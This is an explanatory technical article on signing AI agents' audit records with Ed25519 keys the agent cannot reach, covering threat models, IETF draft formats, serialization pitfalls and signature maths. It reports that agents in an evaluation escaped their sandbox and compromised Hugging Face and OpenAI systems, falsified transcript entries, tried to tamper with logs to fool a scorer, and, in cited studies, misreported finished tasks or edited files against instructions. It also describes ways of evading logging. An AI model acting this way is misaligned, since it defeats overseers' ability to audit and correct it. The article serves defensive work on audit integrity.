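# Signing an AI agent's audit records as they are made, with Ed25519 keys the agent cannot reach

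## Agent audit records and who might change them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files, querying databases or sending messages. It often works for hours with nobody watching each step. An audit record is a structured entry describing one action, including when the agent took it, the inputs and the result. Organisations keep these records so that someone can later work out what happened, but anyone with write access to where they are stored can change them. One remedy is to sign each record at the moment of the action, with a secret key that neither the agent nor a later intruder can read. Checking the signature then reveals whether the record has been changed since. A valid signature does not show that the record was true when it was signed, or that every action was recorded.

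### How an agent's log comes about

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs another program, called the harness, to run it. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The harness sends the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run in the project folder. The harness runs the command, passes the output back to the model and waits for the next call. The term "agent" covers the model acting through its tools and every process it starts, including any script it leaves running in the background. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and its harness.

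*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) draws on compliance guidance to list what a record should contain: the agent's identity, the human who authorised it, the data it touched and their classification, the operation, the outcome of any policy check, and a timestamp. The same guidance calls for recording each event as it happens, not reconstructing it after the job is over. Researchers as well as compliance officers depend on such logs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for using logs in tests of what agents can do.

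The recorder is the component that observes an action and writes the record. The signer is the component that can use the secret key. In most deployments the harness is the recorder, so the software that carries out the action also writes the account of it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that the harness was the only writer in every one. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software itself. The other three keep an append-only log, and one of those adds its own checksum. A language model made these judgements, citing the file and line for each. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen, but the human annotators' sample did not include this property.

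### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A recent break-in shows how much an investigation can depend on such logs. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got out of their isolated test environment and, between July 11 and 13, compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it did not know which model had driven the attack, but it had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, from which it reconstructed the course of events.

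Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The company reconstructed them from logs on a third party's code sandbox, which the agents had taken over as a staging post and where they had administrator rights. Its staff retrieved only "some of the agent logs" from there. Hugging Face's main evidence therefore came from a machine on which the attackers could, in principle, have rewritten it, though the company could compare the actions with its own platform logs.

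OpenAI held the fuller record, and eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that it had not publicly agreed to release it. OpenAI did give access to two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, for six days in all. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents that had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the transcripts covered "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. Most transcripts were missing a small part, in some cases because a reset of the agent's container (its closed-off working environment) had erased it.

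OpenAI attested that the remaining transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary, but they could not draw data from OpenAI's systems themselves to check for edits. Signatures made at the time, with a key controlled by someone other than OpenAI, would have let them test whether the transcripts had been changed, but would not have recovered the missing tenth.

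### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from data. One widely used procedure, SHA-256, produces a hash usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is a one-line record or a year of logs. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing one digit in a record gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash as the first. Anyone who has kept the original hash somewhere safe can therefore detect a change. But computing a hash requires no secret, so whoever alters a record can also compute a new hash for it. If each record also contains the hash of the one before, partial edits are harder to hide. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes such a hash chain for agent harnesses, but acknowledges that an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can rewrite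 the whole chain, and that preventing this would take a signature rooted elsewhere.

The missing secret is the private key in a key pair, two matching values that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Present-day computers cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Some older logging schemes use a single shared secret instead, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, who design secure logging schemes, object that such logs do not allow public auditing. A private key is useful only while it stays private. According to OpenAI, during the July incident agents running code inside the company's package server read a signing key there and used it to forge an administrator's credential, which the server accepted.

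A digital signature is a short value that the signer computes from a record and a private key, then stores beside the record. Anyone with the record, the signature and the public key can check whether they match. If they do, someone able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes. The check fails if even one character of the record has changed, or if the signature was copied from a different record. Ed25519 is a widely used signature scheme with short keys and fast signing.

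### Who might falsify a record

During its run, an agent can write to anything its processes have permission to change, including the log if it is in the working folder. An agent may change files without intending to deceive anyone. *Bounded Loops* reports that two commercial agents were asked to review its code and change nothing, and one of them edited three source files anyway. The July incident did involve intent. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases it saw, the aim was always to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. Some agents tried to edit or delete log files inside their own containers. OpenAI's transcripts were stored elsewhere, and METR detected no case of an agent changing them afterward, though it could not rule this out. However, more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries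 that agents had falsified during the run, all of them small tests as far as METR could find. Keeping the log out of the agent's reach gave some protection against later edits but much less against false entries.

The harness is in a stronger position because it composes the record. Its code determines what the record includes and omits before there is anything to sign, so a design flaw alone can leave the record incomplete. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls, and then saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The saved record contains nothing false and appears complete. Signing it at that point would protect the incomplete record from later changes just as it would a complete one.

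An operator can interfere with audit records at any time, from when it configures what the harness logs to when a court asks for the file, perhaps years later. It can usually write to the harness, the log storage, the backups and, in the simplest arrangement, the signing key. With that key, it can alter a record, sign the new version and pass every check. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites two controls from NIST, the US standards institute, that address this insider risk: AU-9, on protecting audit information from unauthorised change and deletion, and AC-5, on dividing duties so that no one person holds them all. A signature under the operator's own key protects the log against other people, but it does little for an outsider who doubts the operator, unless someone independent holds the key or has kept an early copy of the log's latest hash.

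An intruder who breaks in after some or all of the records exist might also change them. This intruder has no write access before the break-in, but afterwards can write to everything that the captured account or machine can. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' stored memory, describes this weakness in its own software. The program only adds rows to its audit log, but the log is stored in a single database file, and anyone with write access to that file can delete or alter rows. According to the paper's threat analysis, an attacker might do this to hide an earlier deletion or approval, or to invent one that would frame an operator.

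One party can hold several of these roles. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation were also intruders at Hugging Face, and by July 19 agents had taken administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A scheme designed only to stop outsiders, on the assumption that the agent is harmless, would have failed there.

### Four separate questions

A signed record might state that the agent ran the test suite at 14:02 and that all tests passed. The signature is a reliable way to check the record's integrity, meaning whether anyone has changed it since the recorder wrote it, as long as nobody unauthorized has obtained the private key.

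Checking a signature identifies the key that made it. To attribute the signature to a machine or an organisation, the reader needs other grounds for believing that only that party could use the key at 14:02.

A valid signature does not show that a record was true when the recorder wrote it. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents in realistic deployments in February 2026, includes several cases in which agents reported a task complete while the state of the system contradicted them. If the recorder copies such a report into the log, the record's signature will be valid even though the report is false.

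An audit log is complete if no record is missing from it. It would be incomplete if, for example, it lacked a record from 14:01 in which the agent deleted the two tests that had been failing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that an omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor an outside party's copy of the latest hash, so both still verify. When a log viewer reports a signed log as "verified", it has normally checked the log's integrity and perhaps the key's identity, but not whether the log is complete.

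### What sealing can protect after a break-in

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method for protecting a log that has to stay on a machine its owner cannot fully trust. If an attacker takes complete control of the machine at time t, the method makes it impossible for them to read entries made before t, or to change or destroy those entries without detection. The attacker can still wipe the disk, but the loss will be detectable. The method does not protect entries made after t, and Schneier and Kelsey's patent on the idea, *Event auditing system*, states that "subsequent entries can not be trusted".

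From the moment of compromise, t, the attacker controls the recorder, the clock and everything that reaches the signer, so false entries will carry valid signatures even though the signing works as designed. Entries sealed before t are safer, but only if whatever is needed to seal them again is gone from the machine by then or was never on it. Schneier and Kelsey met this condition by replacing the key as the log grows and erasing the old ones. A single fixed key in a file on the same machine does not meet it, because an intruder who finds that key can re-sign the whole history. Later designs also distinguish entries made before the compromise from those made after it. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *BAF and FI-BAF*, ask that an adversary who captures the logging machine be unable to forge or selectively delete entries "accumulated before the compromise".

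The position of the boundary t also accounts for the differences between the four parties. If an intruder arrives late, the records made before t are good. If a harness writes falsely from its first entry, or an operator has had the key all along, t is the start of the log and there are no earlier records to protect.

Signatures made before and after t look alike, so an investigator has to find t from other evidence. In the OpenAI case, by the company's account, agents obtained administrator credentials for the package server on June 26. An alert the next day led responders to the evaluation behind the activity, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Responders did not find evidence of an administrator-level compromise until July 5. If that server had been signing its own logs, nine days of entries made after the takeover would have passed every signature check.

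## How a record is made and signed as the action happens

Until a record is signed, anyone with write access can change it without leaving a trace, so it matters how soon after each action its record is signed.

### Three records from a refund agent

On the afternoon of 5 October, the agent looks up order 1182 and refunds $40 for a damaged item. A few minutes later it refunds another $4,000 on the same order. The recorder writes a record of each action as soon as it has the result, and a signer signs the record with a key the agent cannot reach. The hashes and signatures in this table are invented, and only their first four characters appear.

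| Record | Time | Action | Policy decision | Result | Previous hash | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:02 | Read order 1182 | Allow | Found | none | 91d0… |
| 2 | 15:05 | Refund $40 on order 1182 | Allow | Paid | 5b2e… | 3fa7… |
| 3 | 15:08 | Refund $4,000 on order 1182 | Allow | Paid | c41a… | e806… |

An intruder gains write access to the log at 03:00 the next day, when it holds only these three records, and wants to change the amount in record 3 to $40. The intruder can edit the amount, but the signature e806… then no longer matches the record, and making a new signature requires the private key. Replacing record 3 with a copy of record 2 and its signature also fails, because the copy still has record 2's number, time and previous hash. The replacement would work if the records contained only the action, because the signer did sign a $40 refund on order 1182.

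### From tool call to stored record

In 2026 several authors published draft formats for such records through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The drafts are individual proposals, not standards, but they spell out most of the steps in making and signing a record.

When the model issues a call for the $4,000 refund, the recorder has to intercept it before it reaches the payment provider, and should copy the call itself rather than the model's description of it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) typically puts the recorder in a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy handles calls that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A call that bypasses the proxy leaves no record. For example, if the agent can run shell commands and finds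 the provider's password in a file, it can send the refund directly with a short script.

The recorder may then replace the arguments and the output with their hashes, which keeps customers' data out of a log that many people will read. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, requires this and puts any originals the operator needs in a separate system. Without the original, an auditor cannot read from the hash that the refund was $4,000. Hashing may also fail to keep the amount secret, because someone who knows the record format can hash order 1182 with every amount up to $10,000, a million possibilities, in about a second on a laptop and see which one matches. Farley's draft has an optional mode that prevents this kind of guessing by mixing at least 16 random bytes into each hidden value. But the same draft also permits a preview of the first 256 characters of hidden data, which would probably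 show an entire refund call.

Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, recommends recording identifiers, counts and decisions, and replacing messages and file contents with hashes. A refund amount can reasonably stay readable under this approach, as it does in the table.

The next fields are the sequence number, the time, the agent's identity, the policy decision and the previous record's hash. Most of these are only as reliable as the machine that supplies them. Sahu warns that the time is only the signer's clock reading and proves nothing if an attacker controls the host. The agent's name is whatever the recorder writes there, unless an identity system backs it. A decision of "allow" means little to someone who doesn't know which rules were in force at the time, so Farley includes a field for a hash of the policy. To compute it, the recorder hashes each policy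 file separately and then hashes the resulting list. If it joined the files before hashing, files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same hash as files containing "a" and "bc".

If two calls finish at once and both records take the hash of record 2 as their previous hash, the chain splits. Sahu therefore assumes one writer per chain, and Sharif gives each parallel branch its own session.

The recorder turns the finished record into a fixed string of bytes and passes it to the signer, which returns an Ed25519 signature. The recorder then appends the record and signature to the log and waits for the disk to confirm the write. The harness should wait for that confirmation before returning the action's result to the model. If it returns the result first, the agent can begin its next action while the last record is still unsigned in memory, where a crash would erase it.

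Log software can also cause damage later, because it often reformats JSON, the text format that most of these records use. Sahu computes each previous hash from the exact bytes of the stored line, so adding a space to record 2 breaks the link from record 3 even though the content hasn't changed. The advantage is that people can check the links without agreeing on how to format a record.

### Why the bytes have to be fixed

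A signer signs bytes, but programs exchange JSON objects, and there are many ways to write the same object:

```
{"order":1182,"amount_cents":400000}
{"amount_cents":400000,"order":1182}
```

These two lines parse to the same JSON value, but their bytes differ, so their hashes differ and a signature over one line fails on the other. The bytes can change without an attacker, for instance when a database returns the fields in alphabetical order.

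Canonical serialization gives each object one written form. RFC 8785, a published scheme for JSON, sorts the field names, removes the spaces between elements and prescribes one way to write each number and string. It turns both lines above into the second. The signer applies these rules before signing and the verifier applies them again before checking, so the order of fields in the stored copy does not affect the check. Farley and Sharif both use RFC 8785.

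Sahu instead keeps the main fields in a fixed, non-alphabetical order and sorts only the details of the action. In one of Sahu's test records, the stored line lists those details as rule, approval tier and class of action, while the signed bytes list the class first. A verifier that ran an ordinary RFC 8785 library over the whole record would also sort the main fields. It would get bytes that match neither the stored line nor the signed bytes, and would reject a genuine signature.

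CBOR, a compact binary counterpart to JSON, has the same problem. The number 40 can take two bytes or, with a padding zero, three. CBOR's specification therefore defines a deterministic encoding, which requires the shortest form and a fixed order of field names. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) covers both JSON and CBOR and mostly avoids the problem by including the record in the signed envelope as a string of bytes, which the verifier can check without recreating them. The envelope may also leave the record out, and then whoever stores it separately has to preserve every byte.

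Two different records can also produce the same bytes. JavaScript's ordinary number type cannot exactly represent some whole numbers above about nine quadrillion, so a program that uses it reads order 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, and the same signature would be valid for both orders. For this reason, long identifiers are safer stored as text.

A repeated field would be more useful to the intruder. Suppose record 3 contains an amount of 400,000 cents, and the intruder inserts a second amount field, of 4,000 cents, in front of it. Many parsers keep the last of two fields with the same name, so a verifier that uses such a parser and doesn't check for repeated fields rebuilds the original bytes and accepts the signature. A log viewer that keeps the first field displays $40 instead of $4,000. A strict verifier rejects any record with a repeated field.

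Even without an intruder, a reader can confuse the two refunds if the record omits the unit, because 4000 could mean 4,000 cents ($40) or $4,000. Sahu recommends recording amounts as whole numbers in a stated minor unit, such as cents.

These rules are also easy to get wrong when writing a specification. In version 01 of Farley's draft, the signer signed a hash of the canonical bytes in one section and the bytes themselves in others. A reader noticed, and version 02 specified the bytes. Another reviewer built an independent verifier from version 02 and found that the text contradicted itself about which part of the record to sign, an error that version 03 corrects.

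### Signing the request, the outcome or both

Each record in the refund log covers a whole action, and the recorder writes it after the provider has answered. A record signed before the money moves would show that the agent asked for $4,000 and that the policy allowed it, but not that anyone paid. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt "records permission, not performance", and puts the execution in a separate record.

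An outcome record contains the provider's answer, but it cannot show that a policy check came before the payment. Sharif applies this to refusals, which must be recorded first because a denial logged only afterwards is no evidence that anything stopped the action. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif requires a record before any action that moves money or changes something outside the agent, and expects a second record with the result. The second record should refer to the first. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but paired records suit it because refunds are hard to reverse.

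Sahu uses a single record with a true-or-false field for success, but that field may not refer to the action itself. In the first of Sahu's test records, success is true for a policy check on publishing a software package. The second logs a person's approval twelve seconds later. Neither record shows whether anyone then published the package.

The difference matters most after a crash. Suppose the harness dies while handling the $4,000 refund, either just before it calls the provider or just after the provider has paid. The log would then contain the following:

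| Records signed | No crash | Crash before payment | Crash after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | Request | Request | Request |
| Outcome only | Outcome | Nothing | Nothing |
| Both | Request and outcome | Request alone | Request alone |

A log of outcomes alone can miss a $4,000 refund that was paid, and a log of requests alone does not show whether the refund went through. Signing both kinds of record reveals an interrupted refund as a request with no outcome, though it still does not show whether the provider paid. The harness has to ask the provider when it restarts, because repeating the request could result in the customer receiving $8,000. Putting the same identifier in the request record and the call to the provider makes the payment easy to look up.

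Sharif requires a recovery record after a crash to document the gap. If a session ended without a closing record, Sharif recommends adding a substitute with the outcome "failure". That outcome applies to the session as a whole, so a refund within it may still have succeeded. A request record with no outcome can also be deliberate, because a process that can kill the recorder just after a payment can make a theft look like a crash.

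### Whether to block when signing fails

Signing or saving a record can fail because the signer is offline, the disk is full or the record is too large. The harness can prevent an unrecorded refund only if it has the request signed before making the payment, because it can then refuse the refund if this fails. If the failure comes after the payment, the harness can only hold back the result and stop the agent from doing anything more.

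If the system blocks refunds when the signer fails, anyone who can take the signer down can stop every refund, and an ordinary fault becomes an outage for customers. But letting refunds proceed unsigned gives an attacker a reason to disable the signer, and the agent might cause the failure itself. For example, Sharif has validators reject records larger than 256 KB, so an agent that could pad a free-text field past that limit could act without a valid record.

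A reasonable compromise while the signer is down is to block actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunds, and let lookups like the one in record 1 continue for a limited time. The lookups' records wait in a queue until the signer returns, along with a record of when the outage began and ended. Until then, anyone with write access to the queue can change them. Lookups can also do harm, because an agent can leak what it reads, so the operator probably has to decide tool by tool which actions to block. Sharif's rule on payments requires a prior record, but signatures are optional in that format, so the rule does not by itself require blocking a payment when signing fails.

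### Signing at once or at midnight

It takes less work to collect the day's records and sign the whole file once, at midnight. This protects the refund log just as well against the intruder who arrives at 03:00, because the file was signed three hours earlier and a change to any of the three records would be detected. If the break-in comes at 23:00 on 5 October instead, the intruder can alter all three records before the midnight job signs the file. The altered file, with $40 in record 3, then carries a genuine signature. Signing each record at execution would have made these changes detectable.

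The numbers grow with a busier agent. Suppose it acts every three minutes around the clock, which makes 480 records a day. This is how many existing records an intruder could alter unseen:

| Time of break-in | One signature at midnight | A signature for each action |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 60 | 0 |
| 12:00 | 240 | 0 |
| 23:00 | 460 | 0 |

The exposed records are those made since the last signature. If an agent makes *r* records an hour and the signer signs every *T* hours, an intruder who arrives at a random moment finds *rT*/2 unsigned records on average and *rT* at worst. For the busy agent, signing at midnight exposes 240 records on average and 480 at worst. Signing hourly reduces these to 10 and 20, which may be an acceptable compromise where signing each record is too slow. Signing at execution exposes at most the record in progress, as long as the agent does one thing at a time.

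These counts cover only records made before the break-in and assume that the intruder cannot use the key. They also apply to anyone who already has access to the server. An employee, or the agent itself if it can write to the log, has nearly nine hours, from 15:08 until midnight, to change record 3 before the nightly signature.

Birkholz and colleagues sign a whole session with one signature, so its records stay exposed until someone signs it. If that happened at 17:00, record 3 would be exposed for almost two hours. *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a set of slides for the IETF's 126th meeting, suggests whole-session records for archiving and one record per tool call where someone may need to redact or disclose parts. The smaller records would also shorten the exposure if the signer signs each one immediately.

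### The IETF drafts compared

An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months and, according to the IETF's notice, should be cited only as work in progress. The IETF lists Farley's draft as an individual submission outside the streams that lead to publication. Sharif and Birkholz and colleagues mark their drafts as intended for the standards track, which reflects their own aim rather than a decision by the IETF.

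These drafts change quickly, so it is worth checking for a newer version before implementing one of the formats. Farley published new versions in April, June and August 2026, and Birkholz and colleagues published a second version on 31 August, two days after their first expired. Sahu cites seven other drafts that define comparable records.

| | Farley | Sahu | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
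| Version | 03, 29 August 2026 | 00, August 2026 | 01, 19 August 2026 | 00, February 2026 |
| What one record covers | A policy decision; execution goes in a separate record | One action and whether it succeeded | One event, marked as before, during or after the action | Usually a whole session |
| Tool arguments | Optional hash, which may come with a short preview | Readable or hashed | Hash only | In full |
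| What the signer signs | RFC 8785 form of the record's contents | Main fields in a fixed order | Hash of the record's RFC 8785 form | The record's bytes and a header |
| Signature | Ed25519 as the baseline, others allowed | Ed25519 | ECDSA P-256, optional | COSE, a signing format for CBOR |
| Link to the previous record | Optional, from its RFC 8785 form | Required, from its exact stored bytes | Required, from its RFC 8785 form | One signature covers all entries in the session |

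The signing rules in the last column come from the February version. The abstract of the August revision keeps COSE as the signing method. The four formats establish the order of entries by links, identifiers or position, and none defines a running number like the one in the refund log.

Sharif's paired records fit the refund agent best, but the signing rules are weaker. Sharif makes the signature optional, and the basic procedure uses the agent's own private key, so a misbehaving agent could sign a false record of its own actions. For agents at higher trust levels, Sharif recommends an independent recorder with a separate key. An operator could combine that arrangement with Farley's rules for Ed25519, though the result would conform to neither draft.

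Two of the formats give the intruder at 03:00 other ways to interfere. Sahu's format allows extra fields that the signature does not cover. The next record's link would cover them, but record 3 is the last in the log, so the intruder could add a field to it that reads "corrected amount: $40" and every check would still pass. A log viewer should at least show these fields separately from the signed ones.

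Sharif lets an operator erase a record's content for privacy reasons and leave a tombstone, a stub with the original's identifier, time and signature. The old signature cannot match the emptied record, and the verifier accepts the break in the chain because of a hash that the stub itself supplies. The intruder could therefore hide the $4,000 refund by turning record 3 into a tombstone. To distinguish this from a legitimate erasure, a verifier needs separate proof of authorisation, such as a new signature over the stub.

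## How Ed25519 signs and what it guarantees

Farley and Sahu both build their formats on Ed25519, a signature scheme that Bernstein, Duif and colleagues (2011) introduced in *High-speed high-security signatures*. Implementers usually refer to RFC 8032, *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017). The arithmetic can be done by hand with small numbers, and working through it helps explain why a forger needs the private key and how a careless signer can reveal it.

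### Arithmetic with points on a curve

Ed25519 calculates with points. A point is a pair of whole numbers x and y, both smaller than p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, that satisfy this equation:

```
−x² + y² = 1 + d·x²·y²
```

The constant d is the same for everyone, and all results wrap around at p, as hours wrap around at twelve. Two points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) add up to a third:

```
x₃ = (x₁y₂ + x₂y₁) / (1 + d·x₁x₂y₁y₂)
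y₃ = (y₁y₂ + x₁x₂) / (1 − d·x₁x₂y₁y₂)
```

This operation behaves like ordinary addition, with (0, 1) acting as zero. The formulas hold for every pair of points, so programmers do not need to handle the special cases that many other curves require.

All users share a base point B. Adding n copies of B gives nB, and adding L copies gives zero, where L is a prime number slightly larger than 2²⁵². A computer can calculate nB in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling, even if n has 75 digits, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover n from nB. Recovering n is called the discrete logarithm problem, and Ed25519 depends on its difficulty. The private key determines n, and the public key is nB.

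### Making a key and signing a record

In these steps, "mod L" means the remainder after division by L. To make a key pair:

1. Draw 32 random bytes, the seed. RFC 8032 calls this the private key.
2. Hash the seed with SHA-512, which gives 64 bytes. Keep the second half as a secret prefix.
3. In the first half, set the lowest three bits and the highest bit to 0, and the second-highest bit to 1. Read the result as a number, a.
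4. Compute A = aB. This point, packed into 32 bytes, is the public key.

To sign a record M:

1. Hash the prefix followed by M to get r = SHA-512(prefix, M) mod L. This is the nonce, a number for one-time use.
2. Compute the point R = rB.
3. Compute h = SHA-512(R, A, M) mod L.
4. Compute S = (r + ha) mod L. The signature consists of R and S, at 32 bytes each.

To check the signature, given A, M, R and S:

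1. Reject it if A or R does not decode to a point on the curve, or if S is not smaller than L.
2. Compute h again from R, A and M.
3. Accept the signature if SB = R + hA.

The check succeeds for a genuine signature because of how the signer built S:

```
SB = (r + ha)B = rB + h(aB) = R + hA
```

Verification never reveals r or a. If someone changes the record, h becomes an unrelated number, so only the right side of the equation changes. Making the two sides equal again would take a new S, which the signer can compute only because it has a.

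A forger might choose S and h first and then solve for R. This fails because R is one of the inputs to h, so the hash of the resulting R with the record will almost certainly differ from the chosen h.

Step 3 of making the key, known as clamping, has puzzled many implementers. *The Provable Security of Ed25519* (Brendel, Cremers and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for it. Fixing the top bit stops some simple implementations from taking longer for some keys than for others, which would leak information. Clearing the three lowest bits ensures that *a* is a multiple of 8, which protects people who also use the key to agree on encryption keys with strangers. Signing never multiplies *a* by a point an attacker supplied, so clearing the low bits is only an extra precaution for signing.

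### The same calculation with small numbers

The toy version below replaces points with whole numbers modulo 23, and point addition with multiplication. The base point becomes g = 2, and nB becomes 2ⁿ. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after 11 values (2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1), so L becomes 11. The values of a, r and h are invented.

| | Ed25519 | Toy version |
|---|---|---|
| Secret number | a | 7 |
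| Public key | A = aB | 2⁷ → 13 |
| Nonce | r | 3 |
| First half of signature | R = rB | 2³ = 8 |
| Hash of R, A and the record | h | 5 |
| Second half of signature | S = (r + ha) mod L | 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 → 5 |
| Left side of the check | SB | 2⁵ → 9 |
| Right side of the check | R + hA | 8 × 13⁵ → 9 |

Suppose an intruder changes the amount in the $4,000 refund record to $40, and the altered record's hash is 6. The right side is now 8 × 13⁶, which leaves a remainder of 2. The left side is still 9, so the check fails.

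With only 11 possible values of h, an altered record would pass about once in 11 attempts, and anyone could find a by trying every power of 2. Ed25519 prevents both by using a much larger L.

### Why the nonce comes from the record

Suppose the signer uses r = 3 again for a second record, whose h is 2. It computes S = 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which leaves 6 modulo 11. Both signatures pass the check. But both also start with R = 8, so anyone reading the log can see that they share a nonce, and can subtract one equation from the other:

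```
first record:    5 = r + 5a
second record:   6 = r + 2a
difference:      5 − 6 = (5 − 2)a
so               a = −1/3 = 7   (mod 11)
```

Dividing by 3 modulo 11 means multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Modulo 11, −4 is the same as 7. The reader now has the signer's secret number. The same subtraction works on full-size numbers and takes a computer a fraction of a second.

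A signer that draws its nonces at random depends on its random number generator every time it signs. The generator can repeat its output, for example after an operator restores a virtual machine from a snapshot. Josefsson and Liusvaara note that there have been many security failures of this kind. Ed25519 avoids the risk by hashing the record to get the nonce r. Different records get different nonces, and signing the same record twice produces the same signature, so subtracting one from the other reveals nothing about the key.

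The prefix in that hash has to stay secret because a known nonce is as bad as a repeated one. Someone who knew that r was 3 could compute a = (5 − 3)/5 = 7 from the first signature alone.

Implementation errors can still expose an Ed25519 private key. *A "Final" Security Bug* (Nguyen, 2020) describes an error in the Java version of Tink, Google's cryptography library, that let a remote attacker extract the private key from two signatures. The programmers had misunderstood the keyword `final`, which prevents a variable from being reassigned but doesn't prevent changes to the contents of the object it refers to. A security review caught the error before Tink's official release.

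Because the signatures are deterministic, such errors are easier to find. RFC 8032 lists test keys and messages with the exact signatures they should produce, so an operator can run them through a new signer and compare every byte. The RFC also includes sample Python code, but a production signer should not use it because the code's timing can leak the key.

### What Bernstein and Brendel claim

Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme with a game. The attacker gets the public key and can ask the signer to sign any records it chooses. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a record the signer never signed. A scheme is existentially unforgeable if no attacker with realistic resources has more than a negligible chance of winning. Strong unforgeability also requires that the attacker cannot produce a new valid signature for a record the signer did sign.

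For agents, it is realistic to assume that an attacker can choose the records. An agent writes much of the text in its own records, and anyone who writes a web page or email that the agent reads can influence the rest.

According to Bernstein and colleagues, an attack on Ed25519 should take roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. The best known methods for the discrete logarithm problem need about the square root of L, or 2¹²⁶ steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need almost three trillion years to complete them. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break the scheme.

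According to Brendel and colleagues, the 2011 paper never formally stated which kind of unforgeability it claimed, and their work contains the first detailed proofs. They show how to turn a successful forger into a program that solves the discrete logarithm problem. The program runs the forger until the forger commits to an R, gives it one value of h and receives an S. It then rewinds the forger to the same point and gives it a different h. If both attempts succeed, the two signatures have the same R, and the subtraction above reveals the private scalar a. Forging is therefore hard if the discrete logarithm problem is hard and the hash behaves like a random function.

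The 128-bit figure is based on the best known attacks because the proof guarantees much less. The proof's bound weakens with every hash the attacker computes. A rough calculation from the theorems suggests that, for an attacker capable of 2⁶⁰ steps, the bound limits the chance of forgery only to a few per cent. No known attack comes close to that chance of success, and Brendel and colleagues say that other assumptions may allow tighter bounds.

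They also found that the guarantees depend on which checks the verifier makes. They compared the original source code, the RFC 8032 version and libsodium, a popular cryptographic library:

| What an attacker might try | Original code | RFC 8032 | libsodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a new record without the key | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Make a second signature for a signed record | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
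| Make an honest signer's signature fit another public key | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Choose a key so that one signature fits two records | Possible | Possible | Prevented |
| Choose two keys so that one signature fits both | Possible | Possible | Prevented |

### A second signature for the same record

The second row of the table depends on whether the verifier requires S to be smaller than L. In the toy version, S = 16 passes as well as S = 5, because 2¹⁶ and 2⁵ leave the same remainder. The original paper's description of the scheme included the S < L check, but the accompanying code did not.

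Adding L to S changes the signature but not the record, so it does not help an intruder change a refund. It can, however, mislead software that uses a signature to identify a record. Brendel and colleagues describe an attack on the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox that exploited a similar weakness in Bitcoin's signatures. The recipient of a payment altered its signature before the payment reached the public ledger, then claimed that the payment had failed. The sender searched the ledger for the original signature, did not find it and paid again. An investigator who searched an audit log for signature e806… could likewise conclude that record 3 was missing.

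An altered signature can also break a hash chain. If each link covers the whole previous record, including its signature, changing S in record 2 breaks the link from record 3, even though a lax verifier still accepts the altered signature. The broken link makes it look as if someone tampered with the content, although the content hasn't changed.

The same signature can also be written as different text. Many logs store signatures in base64, which encodes the 64 bytes as 86 characters plus padding. The last of the 86 has four unused bits, so a decoder that ignores them reads 16 different strings as the same signature. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, therefore accepts only the string in which these bits are zero.

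### Public keys that accept any record

The fourth row of the table matters more to an auditor who doubts the operator. The curve has 8L points, and eight of them give zero when multiplied by eight. Normal key generation never produces one of these small-order points, but an operator could register one as its public key.

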